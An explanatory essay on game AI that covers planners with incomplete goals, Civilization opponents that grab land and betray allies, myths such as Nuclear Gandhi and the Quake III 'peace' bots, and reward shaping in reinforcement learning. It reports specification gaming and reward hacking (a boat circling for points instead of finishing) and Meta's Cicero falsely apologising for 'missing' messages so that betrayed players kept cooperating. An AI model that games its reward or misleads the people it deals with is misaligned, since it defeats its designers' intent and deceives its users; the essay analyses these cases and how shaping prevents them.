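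Stolk suggests giving the bomb a higher penalty or, as a "more elegant" solution, adding the soldier's own survival to the goal. With that goal, the planner chooses the gun because Stolk had listed the soldier's death among the bomb's effects. Without that effect, the planner would have predicted that the soldier survives the explosion, and adding survival to the goal would have changed nothing.

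### Radiant AI in Oblivion

The best-known case from a commercial game comes from Bethesda's role-playing game The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion (2006). Its Radiant AI system gave characters general goals, such as eating in a certain place at 2 pm, and let them find their own way to do so. In UESP's *Oblivion Fan Interview*, the developers compare this with a quest in their previous game, Morrowind, which needed heavy scripting to make a character called Fargoth sneak around and hide a ring in a tree stump. They wanted "that kind of thing just happening, without any scripting".

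They said it worked, but that players would never have noticed what Fargoth was doing without being told, or would have found it odd. F.E.A.R.'s developers had the same worry about their squads, which is why the soldiers talk so much.

GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes Emil Pagliarulo, one of the game's designers, as saying that the developers "had to consciously tone down" some of the system's behaviour because it was ruining quests. In one quest, the player is supposed to meet a merchant who sells a drug called skooma. During testing, the merchant was sometimes dead when the player arrived, because addicts from the local skooma den had run out of the drug and killed the merchant to get more.

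Pagliarulo did not explain how the program chose murder, so it isn't clear whether Radiant AI searched through sequences of actions as F.E.A.R.'s planner did. But the fault resembles the lumber thief's. The addicts had a need, killing the merchant was one way to meet it, and apparently nothing in their goals reflected that the quest required the merchant to be alive.

A later retelling in The Escapist repeats Pagliarulo's account and adds "other tales". In one, a man whose job was to rake leaves had no rake, so he murdered somebody who did. In another, a hungry guard left his post to hunt for food. Pagliarulo's statement mentions neither. Both are believable, since our own guard abandoned the gate for the same reason, but stories that fit the system this well are also easy to invent or embellish. The dead merchant story has better evidence because a named developer described it.

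Players of the finished game saw little of this. In more than 200 hours of play, GamesBeat's columnist could remember only one unusual incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. The columnist felt that the cuts had left the characters wooden, and guessed that Bethesda was worried about how players would react to broken quests. Pagliarulo said that designers need some control over the scenarios they create.

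No character in these examples learned anything. Stolk's soldier would choose the bomb the first time and every time after, because the planner needs only a list of actions, a way to search them and a goal that leaves out something the designer cares about. The designer can read the goal and add what is missing, as Stolk did with the soldier's survival, but someone has to notice the omission first. At Bethesda, this happened only after a merchant had died in the game.

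## Why do strategy-game opponents seize territory and break alliances?

Strategy games often have several routes to victory. In the Civilization series these include conquest, science, culture and diplomacy, and a game can last for hundreds of turns. A computer player choosing between a new city and a library on turn 40 cannot practically work out how each would affect the end of the game. It has to score them by something more immediate, and land is an obvious measure.

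### Land as a proxy for winning

Land is useful on almost any route to victory. Farms and mines bring income, which can pay for scientists as well as soldiers. Distant borders give a ruler more time to respond to an invasion. Land also makes it easier to change plans, because a ruler with plenty of food and iron can give up on a spaceship and conquer the neighbours instead. Soren Johnson, lead designer of Civilization IV, says in Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview* that strong human players know how important it is to send out settlers as fast as possible. The extreme version is "infinite city spam", cramming as many cities onto the map as the rules allow.

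Suppose a computer ruler gives land a weight of 1, relations with its neighbours a weight of 3 and science a weight of 2. A border city would add 9 tiles of land but cost 2 points of relations. A library would add 3 points of science. The scores are:

- Border city: (9 × 1) − (2 × 3) = 3
- Library: 3 × 2 = 6

The ruler builds the library. Testers then complain that the computer rulers expand too slowly, so the designer doubles the weight of land:

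- Border city: (9 × 2) − (2 × 3) = 12
- Library: 3 × 2 = 6

The ruler now founds the city and annoys the neighbour. The two options tie at a land weight of 4/3, so raising the weight from 1.3 to 1.4 would have had the same effect. To the neighbour, a peaceful, scholarly ruler suddenly seems intent on taking land.

The formula does not include winning the game. If the library were the last thing the ruler needed for a scientific victory, the city would still score 12 and the library 6. The scores would also be the same if the neighbour were five turns from launching a spaceship, which neither a city nor a library would stop. The formula only works while land, relations and science rise and fall with the ruler's chances of winning.

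Whether computer opponents seize territory and break alliances depends on the game's rules. Civilization V (2010) had a "global happiness" system that was supposed to help small empires compete with large ones. In *Revisiting the Design of Civ 5*, lead designer Shafer (2013) admits that the penalties for growing were so harsh that sprawling empires became virtually impossible. If a computer player's decisions had given land the same weight that worked in an earlier Civilization game, the player could have ruined its own empire.

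Old World (2021), a later game by Johnson, ties territory more closely to winning. Its computer rulers can win only by collecting victory points, which come mainly from cities and wonders, so capturing a city brings them closer to victory. Johnson explains in Designer Notes that this system worked because each map has a known number of city sites. If cities were unlimited, the points would have been one more reason to fit in as many as possible.

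Computer rulers often take less land than they could. According to Johnson, Civilization's designers deliberately stopped them from founding as many cities as they could. The designers also avoided having them attack a player early to punish fast expansion, because such an attack is hard to program and unpleasant for the player.

An opponent can also seize land as a by-product of some other decision. In Civilization VI (2016), Australia takes nearby land whenever it builds a pasture. Ed Beach, the game's lead designer, says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *The successes and failures of Civilization 6* that the Australians needed the space for their cattle and sheep, and that expanding this way can take land from another player. A player who loses a tile this way might reasonably suspect a plan of conquest, even if the program had only decided to build a pasture.

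### Why an ally attacks

Shafer recalls that a leader in Civilization V could be a player's lifelong ally and still attack late in the game to win. One player argues in *Jon Shafer on Civ5*, a CivFanatics forum discussion, that this is bound to happen when a game has only one winner. If the game ends when an ally launches a spaceship, the player writes, betraying that ally is only a matter of time.

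Suppose an alliance is worth 2 points a turn to each ruler, and a surprise attack on the ally would bring a one-time gain of 20. With 50 turns left, the alliance is worth another 100 points, so the ruler keeps it. With 9 turns left, it is worth only 18, so the same calculation leads the ruler to attack, even though the ally has done nothing to provoke it.

If both rulers can make this calculation, the alliance becomes even less stable. A ruler who expects an attack with 9 turns left would do better to attack with 10 left, and an ally who expects that would attack with 11 left. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and if the rulers follow it back to the start of the game, they never form an alliance at all. This reasoning is less of a problem in real games, where nobody knows exactly which turn will be last. The player on the forum suggested letting several players win, so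 that one ally could win without making the other lose.

The number of players also matters. Johnson points out that in a game with two sides, a program can judge a move by adding its own gain to its opponent's loss. A war in which the attacker loses 3 points and the defender loses 5 is then worth fighting, because the attacker gains 2 points on the defender. With four players, the attacker also loses 3 points relative to each of the two who stayed out. The program therefore has to choose its targets, and a player who gets close to winning becomes the sensible target for everyone else, including former allies.

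Computer rulers can seem to conspire when each is only pursuing its own interests. In Civilization III (2001), they traded technologies so readily that they all seemed to be at the same level, which Johnson writes in Designer Notes made them look like a cartel. A ruler kept any technology it sold, and a buyer it turned away could usually get the technology from someone else, so selling was nearly always the right move. Johnson concluded that the computer rulers were playing optimally and "the problem was that the rules were bad". In Civilization IV, rulers refused to trade technologies with anyone they disliked or anyone in the lead.

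### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

In a summary of the talk *Playing to Lose*, Johnson (2008) asks, "Do we even want the AI to win?" The summary distinguishes two ways of thinking about a computer player. A "good" AI is the player's opponent, while a "fun" AI is an extension of the game's design.

GameSpy's report of the talk, which civverguy quotes in *A Good game ai vs a fun AI*, describes good AI as playing to win and fun AI as playing to lose. According to the report, good AI suits games with fixed rules and evenly matched sides, such as chess. It should use every available tactic, and its quality can be measured by how well it plays. Fun AI suits single-player games with uneven sides. It usually has a limited set of tactics and may follow different rules from the player, and its quality is subjective.

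Civilization is an awkward case because its computer rulers occupy the same position as human rivals, but usually play against only one person. People who play against each other expect some treachery. A friend's betrayal may annoy them, but they know they might have done the same. Johnson finds that players don't show a program this understanding, and call a computer ruler "crazy" for the same behaviour. He says designers generally want the AI "to grasp defeat from the jaws of victory".

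One poster in civverguy's thread, who had taken part in the design debates for Civilization IV, thought that no game's computer players truly play to win. If they did, the poster argued, they would attack the human at the first opportunity, since the human is almost always the most likely to win. They would never trade technologies with the human or vote for them in the United Nations. The designers had decided that fun mattered more, which is why the computer rulers don't attack in 3000 BC even if the player leaves the capital undefended.

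Another poster replied that a computer ruler determined to win might still trade with the human to get ahead of a stronger computer ruler. That seems right, so a ruler who plays to win could be a helpful ally for most of the game. Whether the player enjoys the alliance may then depend on how it ends.

There is also some doubt about what playing like a human means. A reader commenting on Johnson's reconstruction of the talk in Designer Notes suggested that a dozen people new to Civilization would not play ruthlessly either, but would experiment, make mistakes and drift between cooperation and competition, much as the computer rulers do. The reader thought that players who didn't know which opponents were human might mistake the forgiving computer rulers for people and the ruthless experts for machines.

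### From Civilization V's backstabbers to Civilization VI's agendas

Shafer wanted the leaders in Civilization V to act human, but later decided this was a mistake. People can be moody and ambiguous, but in a program these qualities seemed like random noise to players. Shafer says the leaders "were all crazy, and in the exact same way." They responded so completely to their situation in the game that little of their personalities came through.

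Randomness added to the problem caused by leaders playing to win. Shafer, who had written the code for the leaders' long-term goals, economy and diplomacy, says that it chose among weighted strategies with a good deal of randomness, so leaders drifted from one strategy to another. Parts of the code in a large strategy game may also not work as their author expects, or may do nothing at all. A player whose ally attacked could not tell whether the attack was a calculated attempt to win, a random change of strategy or a bug.

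Civilization VI's designers gave every leader an agenda, a personal cause that affects how the leader feels about others. Qin of China wants to have the most wonders and resents rivals who build them. Barbarossa of Germany claims every city-state, and Theodore Roosevelt wants peace on his continent. Dennis Shirk, the game's senior producer, said in PCGamesN that leaders in Civilization V had "weightings and scores" but no cause of their own. In that game, Genghis Khan would try to conquer his neighbours, and players knew that Gandhi would eventually use nuclear weapons "because he was made to do that".

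An agenda gives a leader a goal other than winning. If Qin starts a war over somebody else's wonder, the war may hurt China's chances of winning, but Qin is doing what the designers intended. Len Hafer wrote in PC Gamer that earlier leaders had played like a friend on the same network and would betray the player without warning if it helped them win. Hafer welcomed the change because a player can understand an agenda and decide whether to respect it, for example by weighing the science bonus from the Great Library against a war with China.

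Players can also exploit a leader whose motives they understand. Shirk described building wonders until Qin declared war. Roosevelt then declared war on Qin for disturbing the peace, and Shirk could capture one of Qin's cities along with its wonders. The developers told GameSpot that each leader also has a hidden agenda, which changes from game to game so that leaders don't behave the same way every time.

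Some players still found the new leaders dull. One contributor to *Comparing V vs VI*, another forum discussion, called them predictable and much the same whatever their agendas. Another contributor preferred them, saying that a computer ruler should improve the game rather than try to replicate a human player.

Nine months after the game's release, Beach said its diplomacy had not been as treacherous as the designers would have liked. They therefore added Persia, whose bonuses for surprise wars let it conquer very quickly, and Macedon, which never suffers from war weariness and can keep conquering throughout the game.

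### Players who want rivals to try to win

Johnson believes that only a small minority of players want computer rulers to behave like human ones. In the poll attached to civverguy's thread, 10 of 26 voters preferred a good AI to a fun one. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common that preference is, but the arguments for it are worth taking seriously.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Do you want an AI that can make reasoned choices?* argues that computer rulers who are too peaceful distort the whole game by encouraging the player to choose conquest. If the rulers pose no military threat, the player doesn't need to keep soldiers at home and can send them all to attack. The rulers' main threat is then a scientific victory, which the player can prevent by destroying their cities.

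*Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI* (Gomme, 2023) examines more than 200 forum comments about computer opponents in strategy games, mainly Civilization VI and the space game Endless Space 2. It concludes that players expect these opponents to compete with them for victory, follow the same rules, have understandable reasons for their actions and respond to communication. Much of the players' enjoyment comes from tension, which requires that the player cares about the result, both sides can affect it and neither is certain to get their way.

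An opponent can spoil this tension by being too weak or too strong. Some players complained that they could easily defeat every rival, while another complained of being "out-settled by the AI like crazy", with one opponent holding 20 star systems by turn 50. Players particularly hated alliances in Endless Space 2 that forced them into wars. Gomme looked specifically for complaints, so we can't tell from the comments how many players were content. But the comments suggest that a player may want a determined rival and still resent an unexplained betrayal.

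Johnson describes a Competitive AI mode in Old World in which computer rulers dislike a player just for winning, attack one who expands too quickly and gang up on the leader near the end of the game. Players have to turn this mode on, so they know what they are agreeing to.

Mohawk Games' *Old World Update #147* describes a later change that split this behaviour between two settings, one for seizing territory and one for hostility towards a player who is winning. At the Competitive level of aggression, computer rulers may steal a city that someone else is already attacking. They also wait less time before claiming an empty site near another player, and refuse a truce when they are about to capture a city. The Ruthless AI setting now only lowers their opinion of a player who is close to victory or belongs to a strong alliance.

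### Diplodocus and Cicero

Researchers usually design game-playing agents just to win, which makes a betrayal easier to judge. In 2022 Meta AI introduced two agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which powers compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The map has 34 supply centres, each supporting one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Territory is therefore much closer to the real goal than in Civilization.

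One of the agents, Diplodocus, plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the game in which players may not talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who was involved in developing the other agent, Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues an account of one of Diplodocus's games. Playing England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, and with it any chance of replacing its losses, because a power can build new units only in its home centres. It later attacked and recaptured its homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

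Diplodocus often gave up places that human players consider vital and moved into areas that were easier to defend, which looks like strong play under its stated goal. A designer writing a formula for England would probably have put a high weight on home centres, and an agent using that formula would have stayed to defend them. A good result in one game doesn't prove that the decision was good, but Zijlstra began to use a milder version of Diplodocus's approach, heading for safe areas such as Scandinavia when under attack. This was generally effective, and in one tournament it helped Zijlstra match the agent's results for a long time.

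When Diplodocus played Germany, it built mostly fleets in the early game, although Germany is traditionally a land power. This left its western border open to France, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in Germany's fleets. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening, but hates the idea of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well.

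Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and trained agents treat risk. Suppose a cautious opening always earns 40 points, while a bold one earns 80 points in six games out of ten and nothing in the other four. The bold opening averages 48 points, so training for the highest average reward favours it. A person who dreads scoring nothing may sensibly prefer the cautious one. Someone who watched the agent score nothing would think it had blundered, even though it had made the choice its training rewarded.

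Diplodocus, playing Italy, also broke an alliance with Zijlstra, who was playing Austria. It moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players would often take as an act of war. Then it built two fleets, which Zijlstra read as a sign that it wanted to cooperate, and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones when this had no tactical use. Zijlstra began working with it and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

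We can't tell from the moves alone whether Diplodocus planned the betrayal from the start. It may instead have calculated each turn that cooperation was best, until Austria left an opening. Either way, the attack served the goal of doing well in the game, so it was strong play. Zijlstra was playing a game in which everyone expects betrayal, but Shafer regarded much the same behaviour as a failure in Civilization V, because the player's relationships with its leaders were supposed to be worthwhile.

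Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers designed it to send messages that matched its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it would do. Zijlstra says they did this because each lie makes other players less likely to believe the next message.

Before sending a message, Cicero generated several that were honest about its intentions, and a filter checked whether sending each one would help its position. If Cicero was about to attack an ally, every honest message would have hurt its chances, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. The silence came from combining honest messages with a filter for useful ones, and the program needed no rule telling it to stay silent before an attack.

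Cicero's developers wanted it to win, and they wanted it to be honest because honesty helps a player win, so keeping quiet was strong play. An ally who understood the system could have treated its silence as a warning.

Cicero's apologies are harder to judge. After making a move that it expected to annoy a player it was still working with, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time and said that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked this up from its training data, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. Many allies forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating.

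Dharna and colleagues say Cicero learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, but in Zijlstra's account the filter caused the silence and the excuse probably came from imitation. A requirement that messages match future plans would not have ruled out the excuse, which was about the past. The excuse was specification gaming if the developers wanted people to be able to believe Cicero, because it met the requirement while misleading the player. If they valued honesty only as a way to win, a well-timed excuse served their purpose.

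## Which famous stories of rogue opponents are true?

Zijlstra was playing Austria when Diplodocus attacked it, so that story comes from the person it happened to. Many better-known stories about computer opponents have no such witness. They pass from forums to news sites and lectures, and people repeat them because they are good stories. Four questions help to sort the true ones from the rest:

1. Is there a first-hand source? OpenAI described its own CoastRunners boat, but no named developer stands behind the tale of the Oblivion villager who killed for a rake.
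2. Do the code or its parameters allow the behaviour?
3. Can other people reproduce it? The player who corrected "yeild" in Civilization VI and ran the game both ways gave everyone else a test to repeat.
4. Would a simpler cause produce the same behaviour?

A true story can fail one of these checks, since studios seldom publish their code.

### Nuclear Gandhi

According to the legend, each leader in the first Civilization game (1991) had an aggression rating from 1 to 10, or 12 in some versions, and only Gandhi had a 1. Adopting democracy lowered a leader's rating by 2, which would have taken Gandhi's to 1 − 2 = −1. But the game supposedly stored the rating as an 8-bit unsigned number, which can only be a whole number from 0 to 255. Like a mileage counter turned back past zero, the rating wrapped around to 256 − 1 = 255, making Gandhi extremely aggressive shortly before nuclear weapons became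 available.

The game almost certainly never made this error, although computers do make errors of this kind. NZ Skeptics' *Nuclear Gandhi* (2022) notes that programming courses, including some at Harvard, use the story as a warning.

In 2019 the journalist Chris Bratt asked Brian Reynolds, the lead designer of Civilization II, about the Gandhi story. Reynolds, who had also seen the first game's code, remembered only three levels of aggression, and Gandhi shared the lowest with other leaders. He did not recall an unsigned variable in that part of the code, and said that a rating of 255 would have had the same effect as a rating of 3. He was 99.99 percent certain that the bug was apocryphal, although he had not seen the code for about 20 years.

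Sid Meier, who created the series, told Bratt that he didn't know, but he was much firmer in his memoir a year later. GAMINGbible quotes him as writing that unsigned characters were "not something I used for the leader traits", that Reynolds had not used them in the sequel either, and that nobody had complained about a Gandhi bug when the games came out. Meier also denied that a change of government affected a leader's aggression, so by his account nothing was subtracted from it.

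Both men were relying on memory, but between them they rejected all three things the legend depends on: the subtraction, the unsigned variable and a rating that can exceed the normal maximum.

The legend also appeared suspiciously late. In July 2012, 21 years after the game's release, a user called Tunafish added it to the wiki TV Tropes without any evidence. It reached a second wiki that November and the games press in 2014. People who doubted it got a link to a wiki as proof. In *This is why Mahatma Gandhi is so evil in Civilization*, Quartz gave the bug as the explanation and said this was not "a case of myth becoming accepted fact". Many players said they remembered the bug from the original game.

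Players may well have remembered real nuclear threats from Gandhi. In memoir passages quoted by Kotaku Australia, Meier says that Gandhi would eventually use nuclear weapons when at war, as any leader would. All the leaders shared the same dialogue, including the boast that their words were "backed by nuclear weapons". India also favoured science, so it often had the weapons early, and Gandhi used them as a deterrent because one of his main traits was avoiding war. Reynolds thought that players found the threat more memorable when it came from Gandhi.

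In Civilization V (2010), Gandhi really does favour nuclear weapons, though in most other respects he is one of the game's most peaceful leaders. Jon Shafer set Gandhi's parameters for building and using nuclear weapons to 12. The three next-highest leaders have an 8, and most have between 4 and 6. At the start of each game, the program adds a random number from −2 to +2 to each value, so Gandhi's can never fall below 10, the top of the scale.

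Jon Shafer, the lead designer of Civilization V, said that he gave Gandhi a strong preference for nuclear weapons as a joke. The behaviour that players can reproduce therefore comes from a number a designer chose, not from the bug in the legend. The story of the bug surfaced two years after Civilization V came out. Some players may have attributed the newer Gandhi's behaviour to the older one, though nobody has shown that the story began this way. Civilization VI kept the joke by giving Gandhi a 70 percent chance of a hidden agenda called "Nuke Happy".

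### The Quake III bots that made peace

Quake III Arena (1999) is a shooter in which people or bots fight in small arenas. HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* retells an anonymous 2011 post on the message board 4chan. The poster had supposedly left 16 bots fighting on a server in 2007 and forgotten about them. Four years later they were standing still, turning only to look at him as he walked among them. Each bot had built up a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics. When he fired a shot, they all ran for weapons and killed him, and the server crashed.

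HuffPost UK later added a note to its article citing a tip that the original post was a joke. That leaves the story without a first-hand source. Neither the article nor the Independent's coverage mentions anyone repeating the experiment.

The code is a better guide, because van Waveren (2001), who wrote the bots, described it in detail in his Delft thesis, *The Quake III Arena Bot*. A bot chooses weapons and items using what he calls fuzzy relations, which work much like utility scores. For example, if an enemy is in range, a bot's lightning gun gets a weight of 77 with 100 rounds and 70 with 50 rounds. Each character has its own set of weights in a plain text file.

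During a match, these bots track a lot of information, such as the position of a visible enemy and their own remaining health. They chase when they are strong and retreat when they are hurt. But van Waveren says that the characters "do not change during gameplay" and that each is equally skilled in every match. He considered using neural networks to choose items and weapons but decided against them, partly because it is hard to see what rules a trained network follows.

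The bots' preferences could change in only one way. The developers could make copies of a character fight duels, rank them, blend the preferences of two high-ranking bots and give the result, with small random changes, to a low-ranking one. In Debian's *ai_main.c*, a published copy of the bots' code, this process starts only if somebody enters a character's name in a particular setting, so an ordinary match with 16 bots would never trigger it. Once the name is entered, the program switches to tournament mode and adds new copies of that character.

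Breeding would not have led to peace anyway. The program ranks each bot by this formula:

rank = 2 × kills − deaths

If two bots kill each other ten times each, both score 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, while two bots that stand looking at each other score 0. If all the bots were peaceful and one killed another, the killer would rise to 2 and its victim would fall to −1, so the killer would be more likely to pass on its preferences. The code breeds only preferences for items, and has no number for willingness to shoot that could drift towards zero. Blending and adjusting a fixed set of numbers does not produce anything like 512 megabytes of tactics either.

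The four-year match is doubtful too. In Debian's *sv_main.c*, the server removes all players and restarts when its clock passes 1,879,048,192 milliseconds, or about 21.7 days, which would mean about 67 restarts in four years. Real servers ran long enough to reach this limit, since signaljammed (2011), in *ioq3 server drops off master list after ~23 days*, blamed it for a server vanishing from the public list. A forgotten server might still have been running after four years, but its bots would have reloaded their original preferences at each restart.

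Newspapers still wanted an explanation. In *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*, Crookes (2013) told readers that the bots learn, then asked Graeme Devine, one of the game's designers, whether they could end up just standing around. Devine said yes, but probably because of a floating-point error: "The bots may not have found peace, they may be blind."

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so it becomes less precise as it grows. The bots' code stores the time in seconds as such a number, normally with 32 bits. After 21 days on one map, that number can advance only in steps of an eighth of a second. In the forum thread *Long uptime bug in quake3*, server administrators describe faults of this kind, such as jerky flags and grenades that don't bounce as high as they should.

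Devine's answer is a sensible guess about why bots might stand still, but blind bots would not have turned to watch the visitor. The whole story, including that detail, can be explained if someone made it up as a joke.

Other researchers did later make Quake III bots that learn. In a thesis from Groningen, Gerrits trained neural networks for teams of bots, and these did better than the game's built-in method. DeepMind's agents learned to win the game's capture-the-flag mode through reinforcement learning, and Kelleher (2018), in *DeepMind’s AI Is Now Beating Humans at Quake*, reported that they had reached human-level performance. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* puts their practice at about 37,500 hours. That is a little over four years, about as long as the bots in the 4chan post had played.

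### The super-weapons of Elite Dangerous

The third story is different because something strange did happen. Elite Dangerous is an online space game. In May 2016 its studio, Frontier Developments, released an update that made computer-controlled pilots better at fighting and gave some of them modified weapons. Players began to lose expensive ships within seconds to weapons that should not have existed.

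Digital Spy's 2016 headline, *Elite's AI created super weapons to hunt down players*, is typical of the coverage, and the article is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. PC Gamer reported in *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* that the AI "was building entirely new WMDs".

Frontier Developments had partly invited the story of rogue pilots. In its *NPC AI update*, the company blamed a networking issue "which allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", wording that made it sound as if the pilots had wanted to do so. In the same statement, it joked that it didn't think the AI had become sentient.

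Mark Allen, the programmer who found the fault, gave a much fuller account on the company's forum, in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon in the game has 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire. The program finds these values through a pointer, a stored memory address. Allen had changed how these pointers worked so that weapons could be modified.

A computer-controlled ship runs on one player's machine and can pass to another's when the first player moves out of range. Under certain conditions, this handover left a weapon with a pointer to another weapon's data. In Allen's example, a railgun, which normally fires single powerful shots, had a pointer to the data for a slugshot, which fires 12 at once. One part of the program used the slugshot's data and set the number of shots to 12. Another part still listed the weapon as a railgun, so it fired 12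 railgun shots. The heat and power use also came from the slugshot's data, so they didn't match what railgun shots normally require.

The wrong data always belonged to a real weapon, so the program's automatic checks didn't detect the error. Players' own ships never had the fault because they never change machines. The extra shots were often only a visual effect and did no damage, but sometimes all 12 were real.

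This account does well on the checks. It comes from a named programmer, Allen, who had written the code concerned. *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), a copy on a players' forum, shows that he posted it by 1 June, within days of the update. Outsiders could not inspect the code, but Allen produced several other hybrids in testing, including a huge plasma gun that fired on every frame because it had a beam laser's data. Unlike a story about inventive pilots, his explanation also accounts for why only computer-controlled ships had the weapons.

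The hunting had a separate cause. Frontier had deliberately made the pilots more dangerous, and it kept that change when it fixed the weapons. A player whose ship blew up saw both changes at once and could easily conclude that the opponent had armed itself and come looking for a fight.

### Judging an opponent by its behaviour

All three stories give the opponent a motive or a discovery, which makes them easy to retell. "The AI built super-weapons" is a better story than "a pointer led to the wrong block of data". Crookes ended his article by asking readers not to "shoot down a good yarn". TV Tropes' *Trivia / Civilization* now explains that the Gandhi bug was never real, but the story had already spread for years before it was corrected.

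Players also hear a biased sample of stories, because people are more likely to tell friends about a missile from Gandhi than one from Abraham Lincoln. Allen's bug could combine almost any two weapons, so it presumably produced some feeble ones too, but few people would have reported a pirate with a harmless gun. Harmless weapons would have been rare if the pilots had been designing weapons to win fights, so telling a bug from deliberate design would require counting all the weapons, including those nobody reported.

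Even careful players read too much into what they see. Van Waveren warns that people may believe two bots with identical settings have quite different styles, just because the bots have different names and faces.

Behaviour can be good evidence of learning if there is something to compare it with. Anyone who finds 16 bots standing still after four years could load 16 new copies on the same map. If the new ones also stand still, the old ones may not have learned anything. If the new ones fight, the tester could restart the old server's clock without changing the bots' files. If the old bots start fighting again, the clock caused the problem. If they don't, something in their files has changed, and someone should inspect the files.

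## How does a reward decide what a learned opponent does?

The Quake III bots' preferences did not change from match to match. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning changes with practice, and the reward determines which changes last. During training, the reward makes some actions more likely and others less likely. Players then face the resulting policy, usually in a game that no longer uses the reward.

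### States, actions and returns

For a boat in a racing game, the state, s, is its situation at one moment, such as its position and speed. The action, a, is what the boat does next, such as turning left. The reward, r, is the number it receives for that step, perhaps 10 for crossing the finishing line and 0 for anything else. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

Training aims for the largest return, which adds up all the future rewards but gives less weight to later ones:

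G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for 90 percent of its value, and one a hundred steps away for 37 percent. Many textbooks count the first reward in full, which makes every return slightly larger in magnitude but does not change which plan is best. Because chance may affect both the game and the policy's choices, researchers judge a policy by its average return, J(π).

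A typical training program repeats four steps:

1. It plays with the current policy and records the states, actions and rewards.
2. It estimates the return that followed each action and compares this with the return it had predicted.
3. It makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely, and the others less likely.
4. It plays again with the new policy.

Suppose the boat comes to a fork and has so far turned left half the time. Left turns have returned 6 on average and right turns 2, so the program predicts a return of 4. The update makes left turns more likely, and after many rounds the boat hardly ever turns right. A shortcut on the right might be worth 50, but if the boat never found it, the program would still make the same update.

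### A boat that can finish or circle

The designer of our race wants the boat to finish, which takes 10 steps and pays 10. There are also some targets near the start, where a boat can circle and earn 1 point every 2 steps for as long as it likes. With a discount of 0.99, the two plans have these returns:

- Finishing: 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0
- Circling: 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁶ + … = 0.99² / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.3

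A boat trained well on this reward will circle. The designer would have to set the reward for finishing above 49.3 / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 54.5 to make finishing the better plan.

At any discount factor, finishing is worth at most 82 percent as much as circling. Lowering the factor makes endless circling less valuable, but it also reduces the value of the reward for finishing, which is ten steps away.

The designer might instead stop every race after 20 steps. Circling to the end is then worth 8.97, slightly less than the 9.04 for heading straight for the finish. But circling for ten steps and then heading for the line, arriving just in time, is worth 12.9, so the boat learns to finish every race as late as possible.

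### Rewards on the way to a win

The designer could remove the targets, but they help an untrained program learn. At first the boat steers at random. If the finish is ten steps away and only one of three directions is right at each step, the boat will reach it about once in 59,049 attempts. Until then, every race has a return of 0, which gives the program no information about which turns were good. Reaching a target takes only two right choices, which happens about once in nine attempts.

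Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, but these can change which plan earns the most. Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal a few steps away. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If future rewards are not discounted, it can collect more than 100 points by repeating this movement and never reaching the goal.

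The same thing happened in a real experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes. In 1998 they trained a simulated bicycle with a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Krakovna and colleagues also attribute the boat's circling in CoastRunners to a shaping reward.

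The remedy for the bicycle is to charge 3 points for every step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this idea. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. For a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted bonuses are:

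- First step: γ × [γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] = γ²φ(s₁) − γφ(s₀)
- Second step: γ² × [γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] = γ³φ(s₂) − γ²φ(s₁)
- Third step: γ³ × [γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ⁴φ(s₃) − γ³φ(s₂)

In the total, the φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the φ(s₂) terms, leaving γ⁴φ(s₃) − γφ(s₀). If the game ends at s₃ and the designer has set φ(s₃) to zero, only −γφ(s₀) remains. If the game never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero as the power of γ rises, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. In either case, every route from s₀ collects the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

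In our race, the designer could set φ to minus the number of steps left, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the finish. The total bonus is then −0.99 × (−10) = 9.9 for every plan:

| Plan | Return without shaping | Total bonus | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 9.0 | 9.9 | 18.9 |
| Circle round the targets | 49.3 | 9.9 | 59.2 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

A boat that never moves still collects 9.9 points, but only 0.1 per step. The first step towards the finish earns 1.09 immediately, so a beginner no longer has to complete the course to learn that it is going the right way. The designer can now remove the targets, which makes finishing the best remaining plan.

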